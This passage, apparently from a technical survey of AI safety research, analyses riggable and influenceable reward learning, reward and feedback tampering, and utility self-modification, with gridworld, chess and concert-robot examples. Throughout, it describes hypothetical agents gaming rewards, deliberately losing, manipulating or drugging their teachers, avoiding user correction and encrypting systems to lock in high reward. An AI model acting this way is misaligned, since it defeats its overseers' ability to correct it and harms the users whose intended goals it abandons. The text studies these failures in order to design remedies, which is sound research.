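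$$\tfrac12 \big[P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD})\big] = 1.$$

Neither probability can be above 1, so both must equal 1, and $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BD}$. After the history $FD$, the environment is equally likely to be $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, and the child is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning, $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to $\mu_{BD}$. It can't do both, so no such $\eta$ exists.

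The problem arises in environments where the parents disagree. In $\mu_{BD}$, nothing determines what the child should become until the child picks a parent. The proof holds for any nonzero probability of disagreement. In general, the child's process is unriggable exactly when $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally probable, and uninfluenceable exactly when both have probability zero.

No experience could show the child which of these two priors is right. Under both, the parent it asks says "banker" half the time, and it never hears the other parent. The priors differ only in what the other parent *would* have said. In the clinical-trial comparison from his comment on Armstrong's post about formalisms, Carey also likened uninfluenceability to a treatment having no effect on any individual. A drug that helps half its patients as much as it harms the rest has no average effect, but it still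 matters a great deal to each patient. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so individual effects are hard to establish from outcomes alone. A designer faces the same difficulty with a child that asks only once, and so needs to know how the parents form their opinions.

### Asking the nearer parent

The gridworld experiment measures the difference. With independent parents, the agent learned to ask the father, who is nearer, and then fetch whichever object matched his answer. Its expected reward was 5.2, the same as from the imaginary coin. The comparison agent, which treats the mother's answer as correct, learned to walk to her instead, which takes two more turns, so its expected reward was 5.0.

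If the mother's word is correct, the first agent does much worse than it expects. The four combinations of answers are equally likely.

| Father's answer | Mother's answer | Agent fetches | Score if the mother is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | Money | 9.7 |
| Doctor | Doctor | Stethoscope | 0.7 |
| Banker | Doctor | Money | −0.3 |
| Doctor | Banker | Stethoscope | −0.3 |

The average is 2.45, less than half of what the comparison agent gets. If the agent had asked nobody and gone straight to the money, it would have averaged 4.9 by the same standard. Asking the father was worse than asking no one by the mother's standard, because his answer carried no information about hers and the agent acted on it anyway.

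When the parents always agree, both agents learn to ask the father, and each gets 5.2. His answer is now the same as the mother's would have been, so the comparison agent can save two turns without learning anything wrong.

The figure of 2.45 depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's word as correct. If the father's word were correct, the first agent would earn its 5.2. The loss also depends on how often the parents disagree. If they disagree with probability $d$, and both answers remain equally likely from each parent, following the father earns an average of $5.2 - 5.5d$ by the mother's standard. This exceeds the 5.0 from asking the mother when $d$ is below about 3.6%, so an influenceable process can be harmless, or even useful, when the convenient source is nearly always right. But the agent has no reason to check whether the source is right. It would ask the father even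 if the parents always disagreed, and would then score −0.3 every time.

### Losing at chess on purpose

The agent that asks the father is taking a shortcut. Armstrong and colleagues also give an example in which an agent with an unriggable learning process completely reverses what it was supposed to learn.

A coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward function that gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward function that gives 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the sides. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but gets a reward of 1 only if white doesn't win.

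Inverting the assignment changes which coin result gives the agent the pro-white reward function, from heads to tails, but the probability is still ½. The process is therefore unriggable. The agent still gains by inverting, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess deliberately than to win one. With the assignment inverted, it can resign on its first move and collect the full reward.

This strategy works because each reward function is paired with a side. The agent doesn't care which colour wins, and it can't make either reward function more likely, but it can arrange to have each function when it is easy to satisfy. A test based on the average reward function doesn't detect this, because averaging discards the connection between the goal the agent learns and its position when it learns it.

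### Matching an unriggable process with an uninfluenceable one

The chess agent makes unriggability look like a weak relative of the stricter property, but the two are closer than this suggests. The paper's Theorem 4 concerns any unriggable process $\rho$ with prior $\xi$. It guarantees that there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, with a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly different set of environments, that matches $\rho$ in two ways. Both priors give the same probability to each observation after any history and action, and both processes give the same expected reward function after every complete history:

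$$e_{\rho'}(h_n) = e_\rho(h_n).$$

The value an agent assigns to a policy depends on its learning process only through these expected reward functions. Agents with $\rho$ and $\rho'$ therefore assign the same value to every policy and have the same optimal policies.

The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic ones. A deterministic environment fixes in advance what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions, so the only randomness is in which environment the agent is in. Considering only these environments loses little generality. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, showed that, for any finite number of turns, any partially observable environment of the standard kind can be replaced by a deterministic one with all the uncertainty moved to the initial state. An agent could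 not tell the two apart from its actions and observations.

For the child with independent parents, the original four environments are enough. The paper gives two ways to assign a reward function to each of them.

| Environment | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ | $2R_B$ |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 0 |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 0 |
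| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ | $2R_D$ |

To check the first assignment, suppose that the child asks its mother and hears "banker". The environment is then equally likely to be $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, so the expected reward function is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

as in the original process. If she says "doctor", the environment is $\mu_{DB}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, and the same sum gives $R_D$. The father's answers work in the same way. With the usual scores of 10 for $R_B$ and 1 for $R_D$, the first assignment is worth 14.5 in $\mu_{BB}$, 5.5 where the parents disagree and −3.5 in $\mu_{DD}$. After "banker" the average is $(14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10$, and after "doctor" it is $(5.5 - 3.5)/2 = 1$.

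The fractions come from how the proof works. Before the child asks anyone, its expected reward function is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent shifts this by $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. The proof assigns to each environment the starting function plus the shifts that *both* parents' answers would cause. In $\mu_{BB}$, two shifts towards banking give $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. In $\mu_{BD}$, the shifts cancel and leave the starting function.

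When the child asks only its mother, it doesn't know what shift its father's answer would have caused. But by the martingale property, the possible shifts from asking him average to zero. That leaves the starting function plus the mother's shift, which is the reward function the child learned in the original process. For longer runs, the proof adds up the shifts over all possible sequences of actions, one turn at a time. If the process were riggable, some of the unseen shifts would not average to zero, and the sums would not match the reward functions learned in the original process.

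The matching process is an unnatural description of the child. The coefficient of −½ is part of a new reward function, not a probability, and it makes a child whose parents both favour banking worse off for every point it scores as a doctor. The original process contained no such goal. The second assignment fits just as well. Under the first, a child whose parents disagree should care equally about both careers, while under the second it should care about neither. The child does the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of these facts it is "really" learning.

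In other cases, the match requires environments that couldn't exist. Suppose that both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whose answer to follow before seeing both. If the answers differ, the choice of parent still decides the goal, even though the child sees the same two notes either way. With only the four original environments, $\eta$ would therefore have to assign both $R_B$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{BD}$.

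Armstrong and colleagues get around this by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, the notes are "banker" and "doctor" if the child picks its mother, but both are "banker" if it picks its father. They give each of the sixteen environments probability 1/16. The effects of the twelve impossible ones cancel out, so the child expects to see each pair of notes as often as before. A prior that treats such environments as possible makes the right predictions about what the child will see, but there is good reason to reject it, because the child's choice can't change notes that are already written.

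### Uninfluenceable learning of the wrong fact

The chess process is unriggable, so Theorem 4 also applies to it. In one matching uninfluenceable process, a hidden fact determines which colour ought to win, with even odds. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent's first move leaves the assignment alone and tails when the agent inverts it. If black ought to win, these results are reversed.

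The agent sees heads half the time whatever it does, as with a fair coin. If it inverts and sees tails, it infers that white should win. It is playing black, so it can achieve this by resigning. Its goal never depends on its actions, because the hidden fact was settled before it moved. Formally, the agent learns as a correct Bayesian would, but it still inverts the assignment and loses on purpose.

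With an ordinary coin, the chess process is influenceable, since the agent's decision to invert changes the goal that follows from heads. But the example shows that a process can satisfy the definition of uninfluenceability without the agent learning what its designers intended. The designers wanted an agent that tries to win with the side it is given, and the hidden fact about which colour ought to win is irrelevant to that aim.

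*Learning and manipulating learning* also separates how an AI learns from what it learns. In its example, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and there are two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. In one design, the AI must immediately ask one of them at random and take the answer as correct. The post counts this as proper learning, even though half the time the guard is the liar and the AI adopts the opposite of what people want. If the guard says "cake", the AI has learned a real fact about its surroundings, because it can rule out both that the guard is truthful while people prefer death and that the guard is lying while people prefer cake.

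A second, more careful design has the AI find out which guard tells the truth and, once it is sure, ask that guard and adopt his answer. But suppose the AI is almost sure that the red guard is the truthful one and expects him to say "cake", while death is easier to produce. Then it gains by avoiding certainty. It could abandon the investigation, or take control of the guard so that it can force him to say "death", and only then finish investigating. The careful design aims at the right fact but lets the AI steer what it learns. The careless design prevents this, but it often teaches the AI the wrong goal.

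A commenter on the post extended the objection with the example of a learning process that, after every history, assigns probability 1 to a reward function measuring how much the AI's human teacher smiles. The process is trivially uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the AI has a strong incentive to manipulate the teacher, for instance by injecting them with drugs that make them smile. The commenter concluded that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests, and that a useful definition would have to model the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

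The example correctly shows that uninfluenceable learning need not be safe, but the theory doesn't claim that it is. The problem in the drugged-teacher example is a bad fixed reward function, which no restriction on learning can repair. Correctly labeling the quantity being learned doesn't help either. Armstrong compares his framework with one by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, in which the agent uses a stream of data to estimate something called the user's reward function. He points out that this makes no difference to the agent, which just has a fixed rule for getting from data to a reward function. From its perspective, the user's reward function is another part of the environment. The designers have to choose data and a rule that make the estimate follow what the user actually wants.

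The designers also have to get the prior right, because a process is uninfluenceable only relative to a prior. If a gridworld agent is certain its parents agree, its learning process is uninfluenceable even if they actually disagree. The agent has no incentive to steer what it learns and will ask the father because he is nearer. It will then adopt the wrong goal if the mother would have answered differently and hers was the answer that counted. The same commenter worried that if the agent's actions can in fact change its reward function, a prior that rules this out contains strange assumptions about the world, which might make the agent unsafe or merely inefficient. The commenter therefore recommended looking for useful constraints on the actual environment before looking for constraints on the agent's beliefs about it.

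### Why new information upsets the balance

By Theorem 4, for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process would produce the same behaviour. But the two can respond very differently when the agent gains access to new information, so unriggability alone may not be enough for designers.

The child with independent parents has an unriggable process only because it considers $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ exactly equally likely. Suppose it then finds its father's diary and concludes that he is 80% likely to say banker, while its estimate for the mother stays at 50%. The child can now gain $9 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 2.7$ by asking the father. The process has become riggable, as it does when the child overhears its parents talking. To keep the process unriggable, every piece of information the child might find would have to leave the two kinds of disagreement equally likely, which would be a remarkable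 coincidence without some underlying reason.

Parents who always agree provide such a reason. If the child reads in its father's diary that he is 80% likely to say banker, it concludes that the mother is 80% likely to say so too, so its choice of parent still makes no difference. The parents needn't have opinions of their own. Suppose a ghost has already decided on the child's career, and will possess whichever parent the child asks and answer through them. The child's chances of hearing each answer can be the same as with independent parents. But if the child finds the ghost's diary, it changes its expectations for both parents in the same way, and if it finds the father's diary, it learns nothing useful.

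In deterministic environments, any process that stays unriggable after this kind of discovery has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process. Suppose the agent learns from a note at the start of the run exactly which environment it is in, and the process is still unriggable afterwards. Each sequence of actions now leads to a single history that the agent can predict. Since no policy can change the expected reward function, it must be the same at the end of all these histories. We can let $\eta$ assign that reward function to the environment, and do the same for every other environment, which gives an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions.

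The child with independent parents fails this test as soon as it learns from the note that they disagree, because it can then choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The chess agent also fails if it learns in advance how the coin will land. If an ordinary coin will land heads, for example, the agent gets one reward function by leaving the assignment alone and the other by inverting it. A designer who relies on unriggability alone therefore relies on the agent's ignorance, and would have to recheck the process whenever the agent gains access to a new source of information.

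## Planning with the reward model the agent will have later

The results so far treat the learning process $\rho$ as fixed. The child can choose which parent to ask, but it can't change the rule that turns the answer "banker" into the goal of being a banker. In a real system, that rule and the reward function it produces are stored in a computer's memory. An agent that can affect the memory can also raise its score by changing how it will be evaluated later. It might edit the rule or the reward function directly, supply misleading training data, or stop someone from correcting them.

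The *implemented* reward function is the function or learned model that scores the agent at a given time. The *intended* reward function is the one the designers or users want it to maximise. An agent can score well on the implemented function and badly on the intended one, even without changing anything. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) call this reward gaming when the agent exploits a mistake in the existing reward function, and reward tampering when it alters the process that produces the reward.

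### The future-reward objective

Suppose the reward function has adjustable parameters $\Theta$, which could be two numbers or all the weights of a neural network. Let $S_k$ be the state of everything else at time $k$, and let $R(S_k; \Theta_k)$ be the reward for that state under the parameters in force at that time. At time $t$, a standard reinforcement learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

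$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k; \Theta_k) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

where $m$ is the last time step. If the parameters never change, this is the usual sum of rewards. If the agent's actions can change them, it can increase each term either by reaching a better state $S_k$ or by bringing about more generous parameters $\Theta_k$.

Everitt and Hutter trace these two routes with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can influence only variables downstream of its actions, and it gains only by influencing those upstream of its rewards, so it may have reason to influence any variable on a directed path from an action to a reward. The designers want the agent to use the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, from action to state to reward. The tampering path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, which goes through the reward parameters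 instead. Parameters usually persist, so this path continues through $\Theta_3$ to $R_3$ and onwards. A single change can therefore raise every later reward, and the total gain can easily exceed the reward the agent loses by taking a long detour to make the change.

Some variables matter to an agent only because they inform its later choices, as a map does. In the diagram, every path from such a variable to a reward runs through one of the agent's later actions. The parameters affect the reward directly, so the agent can gain by controlling them as well as by knowing them.

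A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but the specific values may mean there is none. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum to every state has nothing to gain by changing it. The diagram also assumes that the reward function's parameters affect the rest of the world only through the agent's behaviour. This assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function and respond to it. Changing the function might then help the agent strike a deal with them.

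### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The board holds three rocks and one diamond. At each time step, the agent's reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. When the agent stands on a tile, its parameter changes sign. The tiles represent a reward program running on a computer in the agent's environment. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

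In the 2019 version, the implemented parameters start at these intended values. In a 2021 revision, they wrongly favour rocks at the start, and the agent can visit a new user tile to have the user correct them. The agent can then change its reward function with or without the user's involvement.

Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach, and the parameters start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Once the objects are in place, the rewards per time step are as follows.

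| Plan | Agent's reward | Score by the intended reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, then bring the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond tile, then bring both | **2** | 0 |

If the episode is long enough to cover the walking, a standard reinforcement learner makes both objects rewarding and collects both. It does the same if the parameters start out correct, except that it flips the rock tile instead. In that case, tampering leaves the user worse off by 1 per time step. With the wrong starting parameters, tampering happens to leave the user better off than collecting only the rock would, but the agent flips the tile because it gets more reward that way, not to repair the mistake.

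The agent also decides whether to let the user correct it by comparing how much reward it could earn with and without the correction. Suppose it can't reach the parameter tiles but can choose whether to meet the user, and the goal area has room for everything. It can earn 3 per time step from the three rocks if it avoids the user, and only 1 from the single diamond if it lets the user correct the parameters, so it stays away. With three diamonds and one rock, the same agent would go straight to the user.

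The agent doesn't need to understand what the tiles represent. If it learns to predict reward accurately from experience and happens to walk over the tiles a few times, it will forecast high reward for plans that include the right tile. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because tampering does lead to high reward.

Everitt and Hutter also describe a hypothetical program that manages a computer system and finds that one variable in memory tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it again. Part of this story has a real precedent. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Designers can isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter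 doubt that such defences would keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for objectives that remove the incentive to tamper.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

Whether an agent that can change its own reward function will want to do so depends on how it evaluates its plans, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

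In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have from then on. An agent keeps its current utility function by choosing it again. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later scores count for less. Ordinary learning isn't self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent's estimates change with experience, but the rule that maps its history to its next action stays the same.

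Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at time $t$ and $h_k$ the history through time $k$, excluding any record of modifications. The paper compares three value functions. Each sums discounted scores from the present onwards, but they differ in which utility function supplies the scores and in what the agent expects will choose its later actions.

| Value function | Score for step $k$ | Expected source of later actions |
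|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k)$ | The policy it is evaluating |
| Ignorant | $\gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)$ | The policy it is evaluating |
| Realistic | $\gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)$ | Whatever policy the agent will have by then |

The hedonistic value function is the future-reward objective in different notation. The agent scores each step with the utility function it has just given itself. Armstrong's robot with two levers did something similar when it earned full reward for cooking and then for washing. Changing Dewey's value learner to score by later values also made it willing to learn. Scoring this way is useful when the later values reflect better information, but a hedonistic agent does it with any values it might give itself.

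The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each submission, depending on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that playing well earns an average of 0.6 per step while playing carelessly earns 0.1. A steady score of $c$ per step has a discounted value of $c/(1-\gamma) = 10c$. In the formal model, the agent changes its utility function in the same step as an ordinary move, so it makes one more good move before its new goal takes effect.

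| Value function | Keep the utility function | Set it to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | **10** |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | **6** | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent values the change at 10 because its new function will give every position the maximum score. The ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes it will go on playing well, so it expects the same value with or without the change. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees that after the change it will have no reason to choose good moves. It therefore values the change at $0.6 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.5$ and keeps its utility function as it is.

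### What each agent does

The theorem on hedonistic agents states that always choosing the constant utility function is an optimal policy after any history. This is because no utility function gives more than 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that limit.

The result holds even if the hedonistic agent predicts exactly how its modified self will behave, because every future action will get the maximum score anyway. Everitt and colleagues worry most about how the agent will behave after the modification. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop. It might equally not mind being shut down, and Everitt and colleagues don't work out the conditions for each outcome.

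By the theorem, the ignorant value function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. The values are equal because the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on modifications, and the agent expects its current policy to choose every later action.

An ignorant agent therefore has no motive either to change itself or to avoid changing itself. It may change itself by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Since the value function doesn't account for this harm, an optimal policy can still perform arbitrarily badly by the original utility function.

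The theorem on realistic agents is that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function $u_1$. The proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally by $u_1$ so far and is considering a successor policy that would do worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, installing that successor would give it lower expected $u_1$-utility than keeping its first policy. An optimal agent therefore won't choose it, and the same argument applies to the next step.

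The 2016 theorem strengthens a result from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which showed that an agent won't change its policy if it does so only for a strict improvement. An ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it, so Hibbard's rule would keep it safe too, but only because the rule breaks the tie in favour of no change. Under the 2016 theorem, a realistic agent's modifications are harmless however it breaks ties.

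The guarantee covers only the histories the agent reaches. The agent might install a successor that would behave badly in some situation, as long as the agent's own actions never lead to that situation.

### What the model assumes

The model lets an agent make any modification at any time, which greatly overstates what real systems can do. This assumption strengthens the result for the realistic agent, because an agent that turns down bad changes when all are available will also turn them down when only some are. The hedonistic theorem is less robust, since its proof needs a utility function that always gives the maximum. An agent with fewer options would have to choose the available utility function that gives the highest value, as the standard learner does when it can only flip two signs.

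The agent also knows what each modification does. A realistic agent could still damage itself by misjudging a modification's effects, and Everitt and colleagues list learning about such effects as a problem for later work.

A further assumption is that neither beliefs nor utility functions depend on modifications. The utility function therefore can't penalise a change as such. This makes the theorem on realistic agents more useful, because it doesn't rely on designers writing a penalty that forbids harmful changes but permits useful ones, such as faster code. The assumption about beliefs is harder to defend. It means that the agent's next observation can't depend on whether it has modified itself, so the model excludes developers who notice a change and react to it. The model also excludes correction by the user, since only the agent can change its utility function.

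An agent that leaves its utility function unchanged can still tamper with the function's input. The chess agent's original utility function is the latest reward it received, so a realistic agent could keep that function and alter the chess program to report a win every time. Hibbard discusses a general version of this problem, the *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. He proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world, but supports this with two worked examples and no general proof.

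The paper measures performance by $u_1$ and assumes that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, an agent that scores the future with its current utility function has reason to preserve the mistake.

### Choosing the evidence or changing the rule

An agent that rigs its learning keeps the rule $\rho$ and selects the evidence that goes into it, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward function replaces either the rule or the reward function the rule has produced.

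Rigging can take an agent only to goals that some available evidence supports. A child who has to ask one parent, and knows that both will say "doctor", can't gain by rigging and scores 1. If the child could rewrite its rule so that "doctor" led to the banker reward function, it would score 10. If it could write its own reward function, its score would be limited only by the largest number the evaluator can give.

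The two also need different checks. An uninfluenceable process passes any test for rigging, but it gives no protection if the agent maximises whatever its stored evaluator will later output and can overwrite that evaluator. By contrast, an agent that maximises Armstrong and colleagues' value formula gains nothing by overwriting $\rho$, because the formula scores every complete history with the original $\rho$, including histories in which the agent has replaced it.

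The line depends partly on how one describes the system. If a designer defines $\rho$ as "the goal is whatever reward function is in memory at the end of the run", then editing the memory produces evidence that this fixed rule uses, and the process is riggable.

*Feedback tampering* lies on this border. In online reward modelling, such as online RLHF, the parameters depend on all the feedback so far: $\Theta_k = RM(D_1, \dots, D_k)$, where $RM$ is the reward model and $D_k$ is the user's feedback at time $k$. The agent's actions can affect the state in which the user gives feedback, which creates the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent does not have to edit the stored parameters itself, because the training procedure updates them from the feedback.

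Everitt and Hutter extend the gridworld to show this. The user's true parameters for rocks and diamonds are now random, each +1 or −1, and the agent can visit an expert or a fool. The expert reports the true parameters, while the fool always reports +1 for both. The reward model takes its parameters from whichever one the agent visits.

Suppose again that one rock and one diamond are within reach, and that all four combinations of true parameters are equally likely. After visiting the expert, the agent collects only the objects worth +1, and both the agent and the user average 1 per time step. After visiting the fool, the agent collects both objects and receives 2 per time step, while the user averages 0. This process is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because the expected parameters are both 0 if the agent visits the expert and both +1 if it visits the fool.

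An agent can also influence its user's feedback or supply feedback itself, which looks less like choosing between sources. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect asks its user a leading question whose answer will almost certainly be "rocks". In another, a city's AI learns residents' preferences through a web form and discovers that it can submit the form itself. Its own approvals soon far outnumber the residents'. The training rule stays the same in both cases, so both are rigging in the formal sense. But the robot's user still gives the answer, whereas the city's AI has in effect taken over its evaluator's output. The 2019 version of the paper treats feedback tampering as a separate type of reward tampering, while the 2021 revision classes it as tampering with the reward function.

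An agent can also gain by reducing the feedback it receives. If its current reward model mistakenly assigns high reward to some behavior, the agent has reason to keep the user from giving feedback while it exploits the mistake. The agent might also shape the user's feedback by changing what the user wants, so that the feedback is still sincere. A social network might do this by gradually altering its users' tastes.

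Most reinforcement learning experiments don't let an agent influence its feedback, but *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that this will become normal in important applications, especially where people provide the feedback. Its example is a personal assistant that learns from demonstrations or satisfaction ratings. The assistant's actions affect the person who gives the ratings, so that person may later approve of behaviour they would have rejected at the start.

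## Learning what would have been said under a default policy

If an agent can influence the people who teach it, one remedy is to have it learn what they would have said without that influence. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with a new agent whose designers tell it to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the person wrote, so its learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the environment alone determines its goal. If the designers instead tell it to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write that function itself.

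A third instruction specifies the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope an hour from now if the designers had not switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. The process is uninfluenceable again, and the person still has an hour to decide what to write.

### From a default policy to a goal

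The same idea can make any learning process $\rho$ uninfluenceable. The designers first fix a default policy $\pi_0$, which the agent never has to follow. For each environment $\mu$, the construction then has three steps.

1. Find the probability of each complete history if the agent followed $\pi_0$ in $\mu$.
2. Look up the probability that $\rho$ gives to each reward function after each of those histories.
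3. Average these probabilities, weighting each history by how likely it is.

In symbols,

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages these results over the possible environments, weighting each by its probability given the agent's actual history. The new process is uninfluenceable because the formula doesn't contain the policy that the agent actually follows. That policy affects the result only by changing what the agent finds out about its environment.

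Suppose the default for the child choosing a career is to ask its mother. In $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's reward function is then $R_B$, whichever parent it actually asks. The father's answer is only evidence about what the mother would have said. If the parents always agree, the child can conclude from his "banker" that she would have said banker too. If their opinions are independent, the child still considers banker and doctor equally likely after hearing his answer. A child who already knows that it is in $\mu_{BD}$ has nothing to learn. In the version with a penalty for asking the mother, it therefore asks the father and scores 10, whereas the original child asked the mother and scored 9.

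The comparison agent in the gridworld experiment was built this way. Its default policy was to move east three times, which takes it to the mother in two moves and then into a wall, ending the episode. The correct reward function is therefore the one the mother would state, and the agent doesn't have to visit her if it can predict her answer. This is why, unlike the standard agent, it didn't ask the pointless question or gain by avoiding the unwelcome answer.

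Everitt and Hutter apply the remedy to an agent that can alter its stored reward function. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the stored parameters wrongly favour rocks until the agent visits the user. The default policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that, under this default, they would become +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. It scores all its plans by those values. If one rock and one diamond are within reach, bringing the diamond is worth 1 per time step. Flipping the diamond tile and bringing both objects, which was worth 2 to the standard agent, is now worth 0. The agent can ignore the tiles and fetch the diamond without stopping at the user.

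An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), describes the same design as a pair of simulations. The agent simulates the results of the plan it is considering, and separately simulates the feedback that the default policy would have produced. A reward model trained on the simulated feedback then scores the simulated results. The scoring standard stays the same throughout the run, so the agent's current and later preferences don't conflict. The reward model doesn't have to be Bayesian, provided the agent itself can reason about counterfactuals. The drawback is that the agent must run a second simulation and train a new reward model, in principle at every time step.

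### Correcting the average by algebra

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a riggable process unriggable without asking what would have happened in another course of events. Their method starts with the reward function that the agent would expect to learn under the default policy. After each action, it adds a correction to whatever the agent goes on to learn, so that the expected reward function stays where it was:

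$$T(h_m a) = e^*(h_m) - \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o).$$

Here $e^*(h_m)$ is the corrected process's expected reward function before the action. The sum is the average reward function the original process would produce after the action if the agent then followed the default. The correction $T$ is the difference between them and is also a reward function.

The paper's example has two actions, $a$ and $a'$, and two equally likely observations, $o$ and $o'$. After $a$, the agent learns $R$ whatever it observes. After $a'$, it learns $R$ if it observes $o$ and $R'$ if it observes $o'$. The default is to take $a$, so the expected reward function at the start is $R$. Taking $a'$ would change the average to $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$, so the correction for $a'$ is $\tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R'$. Adding this to each of the functions the agent might learn gives

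$$\text{after } o:\ \tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R', \qquad \text{after } o':\ \tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'.$$

These average to $R$, as they should. But the first lies outside the range of goals in the original process, which ran from $R$ through the mixtures to $R'$. An agent with this goal gains whenever $R'$ goes down, and would give up one point of $R$ to lower $R'$ by more than three points. If $R$ stood for cleaning and $R'$ for cooking, a robot that had just learned it should clean would also have a reason to spoil the dinner.

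Armstrong and colleagues used a combination of the same form when they matched the unriggable child with an uninfluenceable one. Their combination only described a child whose behaviour stayed the same, whereas the correction here gives the agent a new goal that it will act on. The method also guarantees only unriggability, so it does not prevent tricks like that of the chess agent, which reversed its goals without changing their average.

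### Making the agent indifferent

A related family of methods changes the agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to whether a particular event happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate them with a robot at a concert venue. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can tell by looking whether a customer is an adult two times in three. At the door it can give a customer a wristband, refuse one, or check their ID, which loses it 1. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will. If the human finds that the robot made the wrong decision about the wristband, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one.

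The designers want the wristband to determine who gets a drink, but the robot can make more sales by handing out more wristbands. Its expected reward per customer is 149/300, or about 0.497, if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

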